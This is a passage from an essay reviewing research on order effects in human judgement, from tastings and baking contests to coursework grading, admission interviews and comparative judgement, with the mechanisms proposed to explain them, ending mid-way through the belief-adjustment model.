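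However, the shop's manager chose the order and tended to put stronger whiskies later, and the tasters liked strong whiskies. After Quigley-McBride and colleagues adjusted for alcohol content, age and the particular whisky, scores still rose by about 0.10 points per place, or 0.3 points from the middle to the end, which is about two-thirds of the original gap. The manager may also have saved the most interesting bottles for last, and adjusting for strength and age would not correct for that. Television producers who choose a show's running order create the same problem.

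The researchers doubt that drunkenness explains the result, because the vote after the first sips showed the same pattern as the final scores. This argument is weakened because the tasters had already tried six whiskies, with beer and water in between to clear the palate, before they sipped the seventh.

In *804 Tastes* (*Journal of Wine Economics*, 2012), Bodington analysed 804 blind tastes by experienced wine tasters at nine events and found no sign that a wine's place in a flight of six affected its rank. If the 804 tastes came from 134 independent rankings, chance would typically shift the average rank of a given position by about 0.15 places. The test could therefore have missed an advantage of a quarter of a place, but probably not one of half a place. A null result is also less informative if the pouring order isn't random, because good wines in early places could hide an advantage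 for late ones.

The tasting procedure may also matter. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) distinguishes flights, in which judges can reassess earlier wines, from the step-by-step scoring used in many competitions. Tests of step-by-step scoring in the 1950s found a primacy effect. The Judgment of Paris, a blind tasting in 1976, also used step-by-step scoring, but its organisers never disclosed the pouring order, so nobody can tell whether order affected the result.

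If the whisky results are right, though, going back to earlier samples does not fully remove the order effect. Those tasters could return to every glass, and they still favoured the last one in their final scores.

One beer competition in Iowa City provides a cleaner test than the whisky tastings because its organisers randomised the order. Wolfe and Wolfe, in *Questioning Order in the Court of Beer Judging*, analysed 207 beers from this contest, where pairs of experienced judges scored flights of 6 to 13 beers. The correlation between position and score was −0.11, which means earlier beers scored slightly higher, but this could easily be chance. For individual judges, the correlation ranged from almost zero to −0.54. More experienced judges tended to show smaller effects, but with only 13 judges, this is weak evidence.

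### The first dish on the table

In the technical challenge on *The Great British Bake Off*, all the contestants bake the same dish from a deliberately incomplete recipe. They put their dishes on randomly assigned spots on a table, and the expert judges taste them from one end to the other without knowing who made which. The judges rank every dish after tasting them all, so this is an end-of-sequence judgement.

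Reimão and colleagues watched 14 seasons of *The Great British Bake Off* and recorded the results. *Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* (2025), a blog post that quotes their paper at length, reports that the first dish was 14 to 15 percentage points more likely than later dishes to finish in the top half. In an episode with ten dishes, this amounted to about one place in the ranking. Order made no detectable difference among the remaining dishes.

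The researchers found a similar pattern in 13 seasons of the show from six other countries, so the result is less likely to reflect the habits of one or two British judges.

The second dish does no better than the ninth, which suggests that neither freshness nor tired taste buds explains the first dish's advantage. An ice cream or a hot pudding gets worse while it waits, and taste buds tire over time, so either effect should produce a gradual decline. According to Stumm, in *Sweetest of Studies*, one of the researchers expected the last dish to suffer because the judges would be full by then, but found no such effect.

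The Bake Off result is hard to reconcile with the model of favourites and challengers. Under that model, the first of ten dishes would have only a 4% chance of winning and the last a 30% chance. Real differences between dishes should shrink this gap but not reverse it. The number of items therefore can't be the only thing that determines whether the first or the last has the advantage.

Among the real tastings, only the whisky evenings showed a recency effect, and they were also the ones where someone deliberately chose the order. The two with a randomised order, the Bake Off and the beer competition, favoured early items if they favoured any, whereas most performance contests favour later performers.

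### Quick choices between two things

In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) argue that people automatically prefer whatever they encounter first, and that careful thought can override this preference. They tested this with 207 people at a Boston railway station. An experimenter put two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one just after the other, and let each person keep the one they chose. The experimenter alternated which brand and which side of the clipboard came first.

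Among people told to choose within about a second, 62% took the first piece, compared with 51% of those told to think about it. This gap of 11 percentage points has a standard error of about seven, so it could be due to chance rather than to thinking, even though only the first figure differs significantly from 50%.

Their other experiments also found a difference between automatic and considered preferences. In one, 123 people saw pairs of salespeople and pairs of teams, with each member of a pair shown for 30 seconds. In a timed sorting task, they more readily associated the first member of a pair with the word "better", but when asked directly, they showed no preference for either position. An experiment with photographs of two convicted criminals gave a similar result, although it had only 31 participants.

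An annotator's verdict is closer to a considered answer than to a one-second choice, but haste doesn't fully explain the preference for the first option. The people in Hunt's study had about half an hour and filled in a detailed questionnaire on each gum, yet they preferred the first gum 61% of the time. Their results may differ from those at the station because they were choosing between tastes, while the people at the station were choosing between wrappers.

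### Causes that depend on the palate

Several possible causes of order effects in tastings have no close equivalent in reading. One is carryover, in which the taste of one sample lingers and changes how the next one tastes. For instance, a dry wine may seem refreshing after several sweet ones. Another is sensory-specific satiety, in which people enjoy a flavour less when they have just had a lot of it. Alcohol is a third possible cause.

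Mitchell's whisky experiments provide some evidence for a cause of this kind. He gave half of his tasters an extra whisky before the two they compared. Tasters who didn't get the extra whisky favoured the first of the pair, while those who did showed no order effect. Mitchell thought that a second dose of a similar taste feels more intense and therefore less pleasant. If so, the extra whisky would remove the first whisky's advantage. Hunt objects that the second whisky of the pair should then seem even less pleasant, because it follows two others instead of one.

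Hunt's own data also count against Mitchell's explanation. If the second gum had tasted more intense, people should have called it the stronger one, but 55.8% said that the first had the stronger flavour. A fresh palate could explain this, but the first gum's lead was smaller here than for overall liking. Its lead was generally largest on questions where one answer is clearly better, such as which gum had the better aroma. It was only about four points for softness and sweetness, and people tended to say that the second gum stuck more to the teeth. They may have decided that they liked the first gum and then given it the good qualities. Answering the question about overall liking first would encourage this.

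A longer gap between samples should reduce carryover and satiety. Yoon, Kwak and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Test Location and Sample Number on the Liking Ratings*, compared laboratory and home tests of vegan noodles. They found that serving order affected ratings in the laboratory but not at home, where people left at least a day between samples. They attribute the laboratory effect partly to carryover and satiety, and partly to contrast with the previous sample, which could equally affect readers. A day's break makes all three less likely, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The people at home also received full portions and could cook the noodles as they liked.

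Johnson, Volp and Miles (2014, *Immediate recognition memory for wine*) had 24 people taste three wines and then try to recognise them. They were better at recognising the first wine than the middle one. Another 24 people, who saw abstract visual patterns instead, showed no such advantage for the first item. The researchers conclude that people may process memories of taste differently. Better memory for the first wine could help it in a tasting, but only if memory affects preference.

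Other causes could apply equally well to text. The model of favourites and challengers does not involve taste, so a reader could also adopt the first response as a provisional favourite and abandon it only for a good reason. Attention may also fade during a second response, as it does during a second wine.

Two studies that involved no tasting found an advantage for the first item, though in one of them the advantage was only partial. Hunt describes a 1958 test in which 516 female factory workers wore one pair of stockings until it wore out, and then another. They rated the first pair higher on most qualities but showed no order effect when asked which they would rather buy.

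*Order matters in the Great British Bakeoff and Japanese comedy competitions* examines a Japanese television contest in which ten comedy acts drew lots for their places. After each act, 100 members of the public voted on whether it deserved to be broadcast. Arai and Okazawa found that going first raised an act's share of the vote by about 9% compared with the middle places, and going last raised it by about 3%. A fresh palate can't explain the first act's advantage, which appeared even though the audience hadn't warmed up. But these judges voted after every act and could approve as many as they liked, whereas an annotator has to choose between two responses.

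## Records of essay grading and interviews

A contest or tasting seldom has more than about 25 items, but a teacher may mark 60 essays in a weekend, and an admissions officer may interview hundreds of applicants in a year. Long runs like these can favour the first or last item, but the judge's standard may also drift, so that scores slowly rise or fall over a session. A judgement may also depend on the case just before it, through contrast or assimilation.

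Drift changes the average score at each position, but dependence on the previous case usually doesn't. When cases are in random order, each case after the first is equally likely to follow a strong case or a weak one, so the gains and losses cancel out. A researcher who looked only at averages by position could therefore conclude that order made no difference, even though it had distorted many individual scores.

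### Sixty submissions in alphabetical order

Canvas is an online system that many universities use to collect and grade coursework. By default it lists submissions alphabetically by surname, so a grader who works down the list reaches Adams long before Zimmerman. Pei, Wang and Li (2023) examined Canvas records from a large American public university from 2014 to 2022 in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*.

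They began with 30 million human-graded submissions. They dropped attendance marks, pass/fail assignments and assignments where graders spent less than five seconds per submission on average, which left about 10 million. Their main analysis uses 4.4 million of these, from queues in which one grader marked 5 to 60 submissions. Because assignments use different scales, they measured each mark in standard deviations from the assignment's average.

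Marks fell steadily along the queue. The table shows how far they fell below those of the first ten submissions, in standard deviations.

| Position in the queue | All queues | Roughly random order | Z-to-A order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–20 | −0.05 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| 21–30 | −0.08 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 31–40 | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| 41–50 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| 51–60 | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.33 |

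Marks fall by only about 0.004 standard deviations with each later place in the grading queue, a tenth of what women in gymnastics finals gained from each later place, but the loss adds up over a queue of 60. If an assignment's marks have a standard deviation of ten points, students at the end of a long queue lose about two points.

Weaker work probably doesn't explain why students with late surnames lose marks when grading is alphabetical. The researchers controlled for gender, ethnicity, nationality, earlier grades and several other characteristics, but the queues graded in other orders are more convincing evidence. In about a fifth of queues the grader jumped around the list, so the order had little to do with the alphabet, and marks still fell along the queue. When graders worked backwards from Z to A, students at the start of the alphabet lost marks. If students with late surnames were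 weaker, they would do worse in both directions. Students with surnames from U to Z also had the highest average marks in the sample.

Late work could also explain the fall, since it may be worse and a grader may reach it last. When the researchers removed the last 10% of submissions to arrive, the fall by positions 51–60 shrank only from 0.21 to 0.18.

Grading in alphabetical order, the default, turns this drift into a small penalty for students with surnames late in the alphabet. Compared with roughly random queues, it raised the marks of students with surnames from A to E by 0.016 standard deviations and lowered those from U to Z by 0.017. The paper's text gives figures about ten times as large, but they don't match its regression table. KQED puts the gap between the two groups at about 0.6 points out of 100. The gap is much smaller than the fall along a full queue because most queues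 are short. Graders reached a quarter of the U–Z submissions among their first ten, and only 3% in places 51 to 60. But the same students are at a disadvantage in course after course, whereas a random order would spread the late places among all students.

### Harsher or more careful?

Marks may fall because the grading is getting worse, or because a grader who has read 40 answers to the same question has become better at spotting mistakes. To test this, Pei and colleagues counted how often students queried their marks or asked for a regrade. Both were more common for submissions late in the queue, even among students with the same score. Regrade requests rose by about 0.3 percentage points between the first ten positions and the last ten.

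The researchers took each submission's position from the last time its grade changed, which weakens this evidence. If a student complained and the grader changed the mark, the submission would move towards the end of the queue. Complaints could therefore cause late positions rather than result from them. This problem is unlikely to explain the falling marks, because successful complaints usually raise a mark.

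The graders' written comments provide evidence that doesn't depend on complaints. The researchers used language models to rate the tone of the comments, and found that those on the last ten submissions were 0.14 standard deviations more negative and 0.08 less polite than those on the first ten, again for the same score. A grader who was only getting better at finding errors would have no reason to become ruder, so tiredness or impatience seems a better explanation. Pei and colleagues say that establishing the cause would take laboratory experiments.

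Scores can also drift upwards, as in the short-story experiment and most performance contests. Pei and colleagues cite smaller grading studies that found no significant link between order and marks. The Canvas result is strong evidence about graders working through coursework, but it doesn't predict which way other kinds of judges will drift.

### The essay before

Early researchers tested whether an essay's mark depends on the essays before it. In 1975, Hales and Tokar asked college students to mark mediocre essays that followed either good essays or poor ones. The mediocre essays got significantly higher marks after the poor ones, according to *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (2017). Hughes and colleagues found the same contrast effect in several experiments in the early 1980s.

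Studies of real examinations have mostly found assimilation, in which a rating is pulled toward the one before it. Attali (2011) analysed professional raters' scores on a large standardised test and found this effect, which was weaker when more time passed between two ratings.

*Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* reports a similar result from an English examination that helped decide university admission in one Chinese province in 2011. A computer distributed 67,500 short essays at random among 88 raters. At least two raters marked each essay out of 20, which produced 146,727 scores in five days. For each score, the researchers calculated the share of high scores (16 or more) among the rater's previous nine. Raters who had just given many high scores tended to give another, even after the researchers allowed for how well the student did on the rest of the test. This tendency was weaker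 among more experienced raters.

Attali suggests that experiments and examinations disagree because professional raters work almost automatically, which makes assimilation more likely, while most of the experiments used untrained people who marked only a few essays. Training can't be the whole explanation, because Ramineni (2008) found a contrast effect in the ratings of the United States Medical Licensing Examination. The experiments also put essays of clearly different quality next to each other, whereas neighbouring essays in a random examination queue are often fairly similar, so there is less to contrast.

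Drift in a rater's standards may also explain part of the assimilation. Suppose a rater marks one point too high all morning and one point too low all afternoon. Her consecutive scores will tend to be high together or low together, even though no essay has influenced the score of the next. Distributing the essays at random doesn't remove this drift, because it comes from the rater. It would help to use another rater's score for the previous essay instead of her own, since her drift could not have affected it. Double marking provides such scores, and a study of interviews described below uses the same idea.

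### Balancing the day's scores

Interviewers' scores may be influenced by more than the previous applicant. In *Daily Horizons*, Simonsohn and Gino (2013) analysed 9,323 interviews with MBA applicants at an American business school. Over ten years, 31 interviewers saw an average of 4.5 applicants on each day they worked and gave each an overall score from one to five.

Simonsohn and Gino suspected that interviewers try to make each day's scores look like a typical set. An interviewer who usually recommends half of all applicants may hesitate to recommend a fourth in a row, even though four good applicants will sometimes come in a row. They call this narrow bracketing, because the interviewer treats each day's applicants as a separate group instead of as part of the whole year's pool.

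Among interviews from the third of the day onwards, an applicant's score was about 0.075 points lower when the average score the interviewer had already given that day was one standard deviation (0.75 points) higher. To make up for this, an applicant would need about 30 more points on the GMAT, the business school admission test, or 23 more months of work experience. The relationship was also negative for 17 of the 18 interviewers with enough data to analyze separately.

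The schedule doesn't seem to explain the result. If the school had tended to book weak applicants after strong ones, the earlier scores would also predict a lower GMAT score for the next applicant, and they didn't. This kind of regression can produce a negative estimate even when there is no real effect, so the researchers also shuffled each interviewer's interviews at random 100 times and repeated the analysis. The average estimate from the shuffled data was almost zero.

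Gino has since faced allegations, which she denies, of falsifying data in other papers. Many Co-Authors (2023) is a website where her co-authors report the origin of their joint data. Simonsohn says there that he received the school's files through her. He couldn't compare them with the admissions office's old records, which the office can no longer access. However, he saw no indication of tampering. The files contained the names of real students, and all but one of the files had been unchanged since they were created.

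### Three causes in a run of five

Balancing the day's scores amounts to an informal quota, which can give a good candidate a low score. Contrast and tiredness can do the same, so low scores alone don't identify the cause. For example, a hypothetical interviewer might see five candidates, three of whom deserve an 8 out of 10 and two a 6.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
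| Deserved score | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Contrast with the last candidate | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| Quota of two 8s a day | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Tiredness | 8 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |

In the contrast row, a candidate gains a point when following a weaker candidate and loses a point when following a stronger one. In the quota row, the interviewer gives at most two scores of 8 or above. The tired interviewer takes one point off the third and fourth candidates and two off the fifth.

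The fifth candidate is as good as the first, but gets a 9 from the interviewer who contrasts, a 7 from the one with a quota and a 6 from the tired one. Quota and tiredness both lower the score, and one way to separate them is to change the earlier candidates. If the first and third candidates had also deserved only a 6, the interviewer with a quota would not have used it up and would give the fifth candidate an 8. The tired interviewer would still give a 6, and the one who contrasts would still give a 9 because the fourth candidate is unchanged.

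In real records, the effect of tiredness should depend on the number of earlier candidates, the effect of a quota on how well they did as a group, and the effect of contrast mainly on the last candidate. Breaks can also help distinguish these effects. A coffee break may relieve tiredness and weaken the memory of the last candidate, but it shouldn't affect a daily quota. A night's sleep is less informative because it could end all three effects.

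Real interviewers may do all of these things at once, and tiredness could make them harsher, more generous or careless. It takes thousands of interviews to separate such small effects from ordinary disagreement about candidates.

The MBA interviewers showed little sign of tiredness. Each additional interview lowered the next score by only 0.01 to 0.02 points, not significantly different from zero. Simonsohn and Gino used two tests to distinguish a quota effect from a contrast effect.

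One test used five subscores, for qualities such as communication skills and ability to work in teams. If contrast affects ratings, an eloquent applicant should make the next one seem less articulate, and the subscores should show it. Interviewers have little reason to balance subscores over a day and may not even remember them. Earlier subscores had no significant effect on later ones, which Simonsohn and Gino take as evidence against contrast. But the estimated effect for the average of the five subscores was −0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.08, compared with −0.09 for the overall score. The effect on the subscores may therefore be just as large.

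The other test checked whether earlier scores had more influence later in the day, when an interviewer with a quota should feel more pressure to balance the scores. Their influence grew from an estimated −0.03 in the second interview to −0.10 in the last. The researchers acknowledge that contrast might also grow stronger over a day, so this result supports the quota explanation but doesn't rule out contrast.

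### The previous candidate

*Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments* (Radbruch and Schiprowski, 2024) is a larger study that separates the last candidate from the rest. It uses records from two selection processes. A German programme for gifted students held 29,466 interviews for study grants, with each interviewer seeing 12 candidates over a weekend. A consulting company held 8,423 job interviews, usually three per interviewer per day. Neither had an official quota for the day or weekend, and the order of candidates was as good as random.

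To judge how good the previous candidate was, the researchers used scores that two other assessors had given independently, rather than the interviewer's own opinion. Those assessors had seen the candidate among different competitors, so the interviewer's mood or standards could not affect their scores. The researchers also registered their main analysis of the grant interviews in advance, which left them less freedom to pick a method that gave a striking result.

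A stronger previous candidate lowered the next candidate's rating. In the grant interviews, this effect was about a quarter as large as the effect of an equal drop in the next candidate's own measured quality, and in the job interviews it was almost half as large as the effect of such a drop.

The yes-or-no decisions show the same pattern. Grant interviewers approved 37% of candidates overall, but the chance of a yes was about 6 percentage points lower right after another yes. At the consulting company, 31% of interviews ended in a recommendation to hire, and the chance of a yes was about 13 points lower right after another yes. Each candidate had other assessments, but these did not cancel the effect. If one more of the candidates seen just before someone's interviews got a yes, that person's final chance of a grant or a job fell by about a fifth.

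The researchers favor contrast as the explanation, and several details support it. In the grant interviews, the previous candidate's score mattered about three times as much as the average other candidate's, whereas a simple quota would weight every score equally. The effect was stronger when the two candidates were similar, for instance in gender and field of study. It roughly halved when the interviews were at least an hour apart, and was close to zero when a night separated them.

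A candidate's rating for one quality also affected the next candidate's rating for that quality more than for other qualities. A candidate who is excellent at mathematics should therefore lower the next candidate's rating for mathematics more than the rating for teamwork. Simonsohn and Gino looked for this kind of contrast in their subscores and did not find it.

Among the MBA interviewers, the influence of earlier scores grew towards the end of the day, whereas in the grant interviews the effect of a previous yes shrank from about 10 percentage points in the second and third interviews to about 3 in the last three. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that as interviewers meet more candidates, they have more people to compare the next one with, so the previous one matters less. This would also explain why the effect was larger at the consulting company, where interviewers met only three people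 a day.

These results don't rule out a quota. Grant interviewers gave lower ratings when the other candidates, including those who came later, were strong on average. They could revise their ratings until the final meeting, so they probably adjusted them after seeing everyone. Radbruch and Schiprowski accept that an informal target could explain this part of the effect. Contrast and a quota may therefore both influence ratings, and the daily average in the MBA study may reflect both.

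The gambler's fallacy, the belief that after several yeses a no is due, is another possible explanation. Chen and colleagues (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires also tended to alternate their decisions, and attributed this to the fallacy. Radbruch and Schiprowski say that simple versions of this explanation don't fit the interview data well, but that they can't rule out more complicated ones.

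Interviewers who had taken part in many earlier workshops or interview days were as strongly affected as newcomers. Giving the grant programme's interviewers information about the problem didn't help either. More independent assessments would reduce the effect, as would an order that avoids placing a candidate after a very strong one.

### Two essays at once

Some schools and examiners use comparative judgement instead of marking. A teacher reads two essays and picks the better one. The organisers collect many choices from several teachers and fit the Bradley–Terry model to them to give each student a score, as Loughborough University's *Getting it right* explains. The teacher's task is the closest one outside AI to annotating a preference pair.

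Choosing between two essays should remove much of the drift that affects marks, because a teacher who becomes harsher over an afternoon is harsher towards both essays, so the choice need not change. Similarly, an unusually good essay in the previous pair may make both of the next two look worse. But comparative judgement has an order within each pair as well as across the session. In the work behind *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022), 15 examiners each judged 100 pairs.

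The obvious measure of an order effect is how often the left-hand essay wins, but researchers have studied other distractions. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* tested whether judges respond to appearance, handwriting, spelling and grammar, and missing answers, but did not test position. *Can AI solve handwriting bias*, by No More Marking, a company that runs comparative judgement assessments, describes a teacher who chose the left-hand essay and later admitted that poor handwriting had put her off the better one on the right. Handwriting does not affect comparisons of typed AI responses, and one case cannot show whether teachers favour the left-hand essay.

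Human judges agree with each other about 85% of the time, according to No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*. An order effect could explain some of the other 15%, but so could differences of taste and mistakes. If a platform randomly chose which side each essay appeared on and recorded it, 10,000 choices would be enough to detect a bias of two or three percentage points towards one side.

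## Explanations of order effects

Order effects differ in direction as well as size. Judges tend to favour singers and skaters who perform late, but they also tend to favour the first wine and the first baked dish they taste, and coursework marks fall as a grader works through the pile. Psychologists have proposed several causes, most of which can benefit either early or late items, depending on how good the items are or when the judge has to commit to a score.

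### Direction of comparison

People who view two flats in a row tend to check the second flat's features against their memory of the first, because the second is the one in front of them. Houston, Sherman and Baker studied this one-way comparison in 1989, building on Tversky's theory of how people judge similarity.

*Beware how you compare* (Englund and Hellström, 2013) describes how a judge measures one option, the subject, against the other, the referent. Features that both options share cancel out because they don't help the judge choose. The judge then looks for each of the subject's remaining features in the referent. The judge doesn't look for features that only the referent has, so they count for less.

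Suppose only the first of two flats has a fireplace and only the second has a bathtub. A viewer in the second flat notices the bathtub and remembers that the first flat had none. The fireplace may not come to mind, so the second flat seems better. If the first flat was damp and the second is noisy, the noise counts for more and the first flat seems better. Later items therefore seem better when their unique features are good and worse when those features are bad.

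Experiments test this by controlling which features the options share. In *Reasons for the Referent*, Hodges used pairs of student-government candidates and college courses. The two options shared either their good features or their bad ones and differed in the rest. In earlier experiments of this kind, the second option's unique features disproportionately influenced people's preferences. Hodges found that this influence shrank when people listed reasons for their opinions before rating the options.

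Bruine de Bruin suggested that late skaters and singers have an advantage because judges notice what sets each new performer apart. Everyone at a skating championship is good, so a distinctive feature is probably a strength. In a Nature News article republished by BioEd Online, she said the judge asks whether the last skater had "this neat new thing". The decision scientist Dan Ariely objected in the same article that flaws stand out more in many other situations, where scores may fall as the event goes on.

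The explanation fits elite skating better than it fits Eurovision's opening song, which did about as well as the last song even though it had no earlier song to outdo. It also has trouble explaining why tasters favoured the first wine when the wines were identical, since identical wines have no unique features.

The Bake Off result may fit this theory. A deliberately incomplete recipe produces plenty of flaws, and if flaws are what distinguish the dishes, every dish except the first should suffer from comparison with the one before. That would give the first dish an advantage and leave the others equal, as the researchers found. But a steady rise like Eurovision's requires the gains to add up from one act to the next. If losses added up similarly, the ninth dish should do worse than the second, but it doesn't. The theory has no rule for when the effects of successive comparisons should accumulate.

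### What makes one item the subject?

In a sequence, the newer item is a natural subject of a comparison, but the wording of a question can also decide which item people start from. In *Asking comparative questions* (1995), Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann tested this in four studies with 118 students and 617 other adults. Hellström reports in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference* that 35% of students found tennis more exciting when the answer options compared tennis with soccer, and 77% did when the options compared soccer with tennis.

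If tennis has exciting features that soccer lacks, making tennis the subject should help it, but tennis did worse. When students compared their male and female teachers, however, the group named first did better. About 55% found the male teachers more empathic when the question named them first, against 12% when it named them second. The wording clearly matters, but the checklist account doesn't predict which option it will favor.

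Englund and Hellström tested whether position alone could produce an order effect. In their earlier work, people saw two words side by side on a page, such as "apple" and "pear", and chose a statement such as "apple I like more than pear". Participants tended to prefer the left-hand word when both things were pleasant, and the right-hand word when both were unpleasant, as with "headache" and "stomach ache".

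In the first follow-up, 168 Swedish students compared 24 such pairs, with arrows pointing to the preferred word instead of sentences that made one word the subject. The link between pleasantness and position disappeared. In the second, the researchers brought the sentences back and put one word above the other. The link returned, in favour of the upper word in pleasant pairs.

A word therefore gained influence when a sentence started from it, not merely when participants read it first. However, these were single familiar words that stayed in view, so the participants had nothing to remember. A judge who has to recall the first item may compare the items in a particular direction even if the question doesn't prompt it.

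### Calibration

If a professor gives the first student of the day an A and the next student does far better, both get the same grade because there is no higher one. Giving the first student a B is safer because it leaves room for both higher and lower grades.

Unkelbach and Memmert explain order effects through calibration. Judges have to turn what they see into a limited set of grades, and early on they don't know how good or bad the performances will get. They avoid the extreme grades until they know the range, so strong early performers score too low and weak ones too high.

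To test this, researchers filmed real university oral exams and showed six of them in a row to 85 students and 16 professors who gave such exams. Some judges saw a given exam first, and others saw it fifth. Judges gave good exams an A 11.5% of the time when shown fifth and never when shown first. They failed poor exams 30.6% of the time when shown fifth and 22.4% when shown first. Because the recordings were identical, the performances could not have improved with practice or a warmer audience.

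By the fifth exam, though, the judges had seen four others, and the contrast might have made their grades more extreme. A second experiment removed this possibility by asking gymnastics judges to rate only one routine as "bad", "average" or "good". Half of them expected to rate seven more afterwards. Of the judges who expected only one routine, 57% rated it "bad" or "good", compared with 25% of those who expected eight.

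Nobody in that experiment had seen an earlier routine, so the difference came from either the expectation of more routines or chance. The percentages suggest about 20 judges per group, and chance would produce a gap this large between such small groups about one time in 20.

Similarly, football referees gave far fewer yellow cards in the first 15 minutes than later across 1,836 matches in Germany's top league. Play may be less rough at the start, so Unkelbach and Memmert also showed referees ten filmed fouls. Experts thought each foul had about a 50% chance of deserving a card. Referees who saw the fouls in match order, as a series, gave cards for 36.4% of them, compared with 47.3% for referees who judged each foul on its own, in random order.

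A rival theory, decision by sampling, makes similar predictions without assuming that judges worry about consistency. It holds that a referee judges a foul by ranking it against others that come to mind. Early in a match, these come from the referee's whole career and include some terrible ones, so a bad foul seems fairly ordinary. Later, they come mostly from the current match, so the same foul ranks among the worst. This could explain the football results, but it doesn't explain why merely expecting more routines would change a gymnastics judge's first score.

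Calibration occurs only when judges are uncertain what score a performance deserves. They have no such uncertainty when a stopwatch measures the performance or a student answers everything perfectly. The effect should also be stronger when the series is long and the stakes are high. Experience may not reduce it, because experts are less uncertain but may also care more about being consistent.

Calibration lowers the scores of good early performances and raises those of poor ones, so it makes average scores rise over a contest only if most performers are good, which is a fair assumption at a skating championship. The success of Eurovision's opening song is harder to explain, because calibration should affect that song most. At the New Wave contest, the advantage of singing late did not fade over the three days, although the judges should have known the range of performances by the end, unless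 they recalibrated each day.

The calibration explanation also fits coursework marks poorly. If most submissions deserve high marks, calibration should make marks rise through the grading queue, but they fell in the Canvas records.

Unkelbach and Memmert suggest that judges wait until the end to give scores, and early evidence indicates that this removes the effect. However, judges may still form provisional scores as they go, as Bruine de Bruin suspects Eurovision's early juries did, and then adjust them too little.

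### Fading attention and settling

The first item often gets a judge's full attention. Mantonakis and colleagues expected the first wine to benefit from this and from having no earlier wines to be confused with. They also cite Carney and Banaji's suggestion that people learn from everyday life to expect the first item in a series to be the best.

Fading attention can favour either early or late items, because a tired judge may overlook a late item's strengths or its mistakes. The graders in the Canvas records became harsher, whereas inattention alone might have led them to miss errors and give higher marks. Fading attention probably hurts late items most when their strengths are harder to notice than their weaknesses.

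Another cause is satisficing, which means accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon described in 1955 how people often do this. In the strict form, the person stops looking after finding such an option. The wine tasters had to try every glass, so for them satisficing meant keeping the first wine as their favourite unless a later one gave them a definite reason to switch.

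Settling on the first item explains why its advantage was larger for similar whiskies and unbranded gum, which give people few reasons to switch. It cannot explain why singers who perform late gain an advantage, or why the last of five wines beat the middle three.

It is unclear which explanation fits the Bake Off judges. If their attention faded steadily, the dishes should do steadily worse along the table, but only the first dish stood out. Settling for the first good dish would favour the first one and could leave the others level, but the judges could not stop there because they had to rank every dish.

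People may consider options in sequence even when they can see them all at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *Examining the Mechanics of Different Types of Choice* describes how the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel reached this conclusion. People tend to pick from the middle when choosing cereal from a shelf or guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question. But she found a small preference for the first and last items on menus, and voters tend to favour the first name on a ballot. She attributes the menu preference to diners reading one line at a time, even though they see the whole page.

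Bar-Hillel attributes the preference for the ends of a menu to better memory for those items. Dreben and colleagues found at most a weak link between memory and ratings, which makes this explanation less convincing. But their experiment tested impressions of one person, and a diner choosing from 40 dishes depends more on memory, because the diner can't choose a forgotten dish.

### Distortion towards an early favourite

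Settling doesn't change a person's view of the later options, so a taster may think the second wine is just as good and still stay with the first. Distortion changes how the second wine seems to taste. Once one option is ahead, people interpret new information in its favour, which increases its lead and makes them more likely to do the same with the next piece.

This can reverse a choice, as an example with invented numbers shows. Someone choosing between two restaurants, A and B, reads three reviews. The first favours A by one point, the second is neutral and the third favours B by one point, so the reviews favour neither restaurant overall. But the reader judges each new review to be half a point more favourable to whichever restaurant is already ahead.

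| Reviews in order | How the reader interprets them | Final lead |
|---|---|---|
| A by 1, neutral, B by 1 | A by 1, A by 0.5, B by 0.5 | A by 1 |
| B by 1, neutral, A by 1 | B by 1, B by 0.5, A by 0.5 | B by 1 |

In *Choosing an Inferior Alternative* (2006), Russo, Carlson and Meloy first gave people information that favoured the option they would otherwise have liked less. Because that option took an early lead, people tended to interpret later information in its favour, and this could make them choose it even though it was worse by their own standards.

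Other experiments show people adjusting their view of the evidence to fit a conclusion. In one, Holyoak and Simon (1999) gave people a complicated fictional legal case with arguments on both sides. *The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) reports that people's assessments of the arguments moved towards the verdict they reached. Researchers call this a coherence shift. This shift is weaker evidence for an order effect, because the verdict may have depended on something other than the evidence people read first. Only experiments that control the order can show that an early lead causes the distortion.

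When people judge whole options one after another, the first is in the lead before they have seen the second. That could explain the advantage of the first wine and the first gum. People also gave the first gum better marks for qualities such as aroma, which could reflect distortion too, unless they based those marks on their overall opinion.

Distortion requires information that is open to interpretation. A reviewer's remark that a restaurant is "lively" can count for or against it, whereas a price of £90 is less ambiguous. Distortion also requires a favourite, which someone scoring 25 acts one by one may not keep in mind. It therefore does not explain why late performers gain in contests.

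### Belief adjustment

The belief-adjustment model, which Hogarth and Einhorn published in 1992, predicts both primacy and recency, and it specifies conditions for each. It describes a person who updates one opinion as evidence arrives, such as a juror deciding whether a defendant is guilty. White and colleagues set out the main equation:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k\,[\,s(x_k) - R\,]$$

$S_k$ is the person's opinion after $k$ pieces of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $S_{k-1}$ is their opinion just before the latest piece. $s(x_k)$ is the value they place on that piece, and $R$ is the reference point they compare it with. $w_k$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how far the opinion moves.

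The weight depends on the current opinion:

$$w_k = \begin{cases} \alpha\, S_{k-1} & \text{if } s(x_k) \le R \\ \beta\,(1 - S_{k-1}) & \text{if } s(x_k) > R \end{cases}$$

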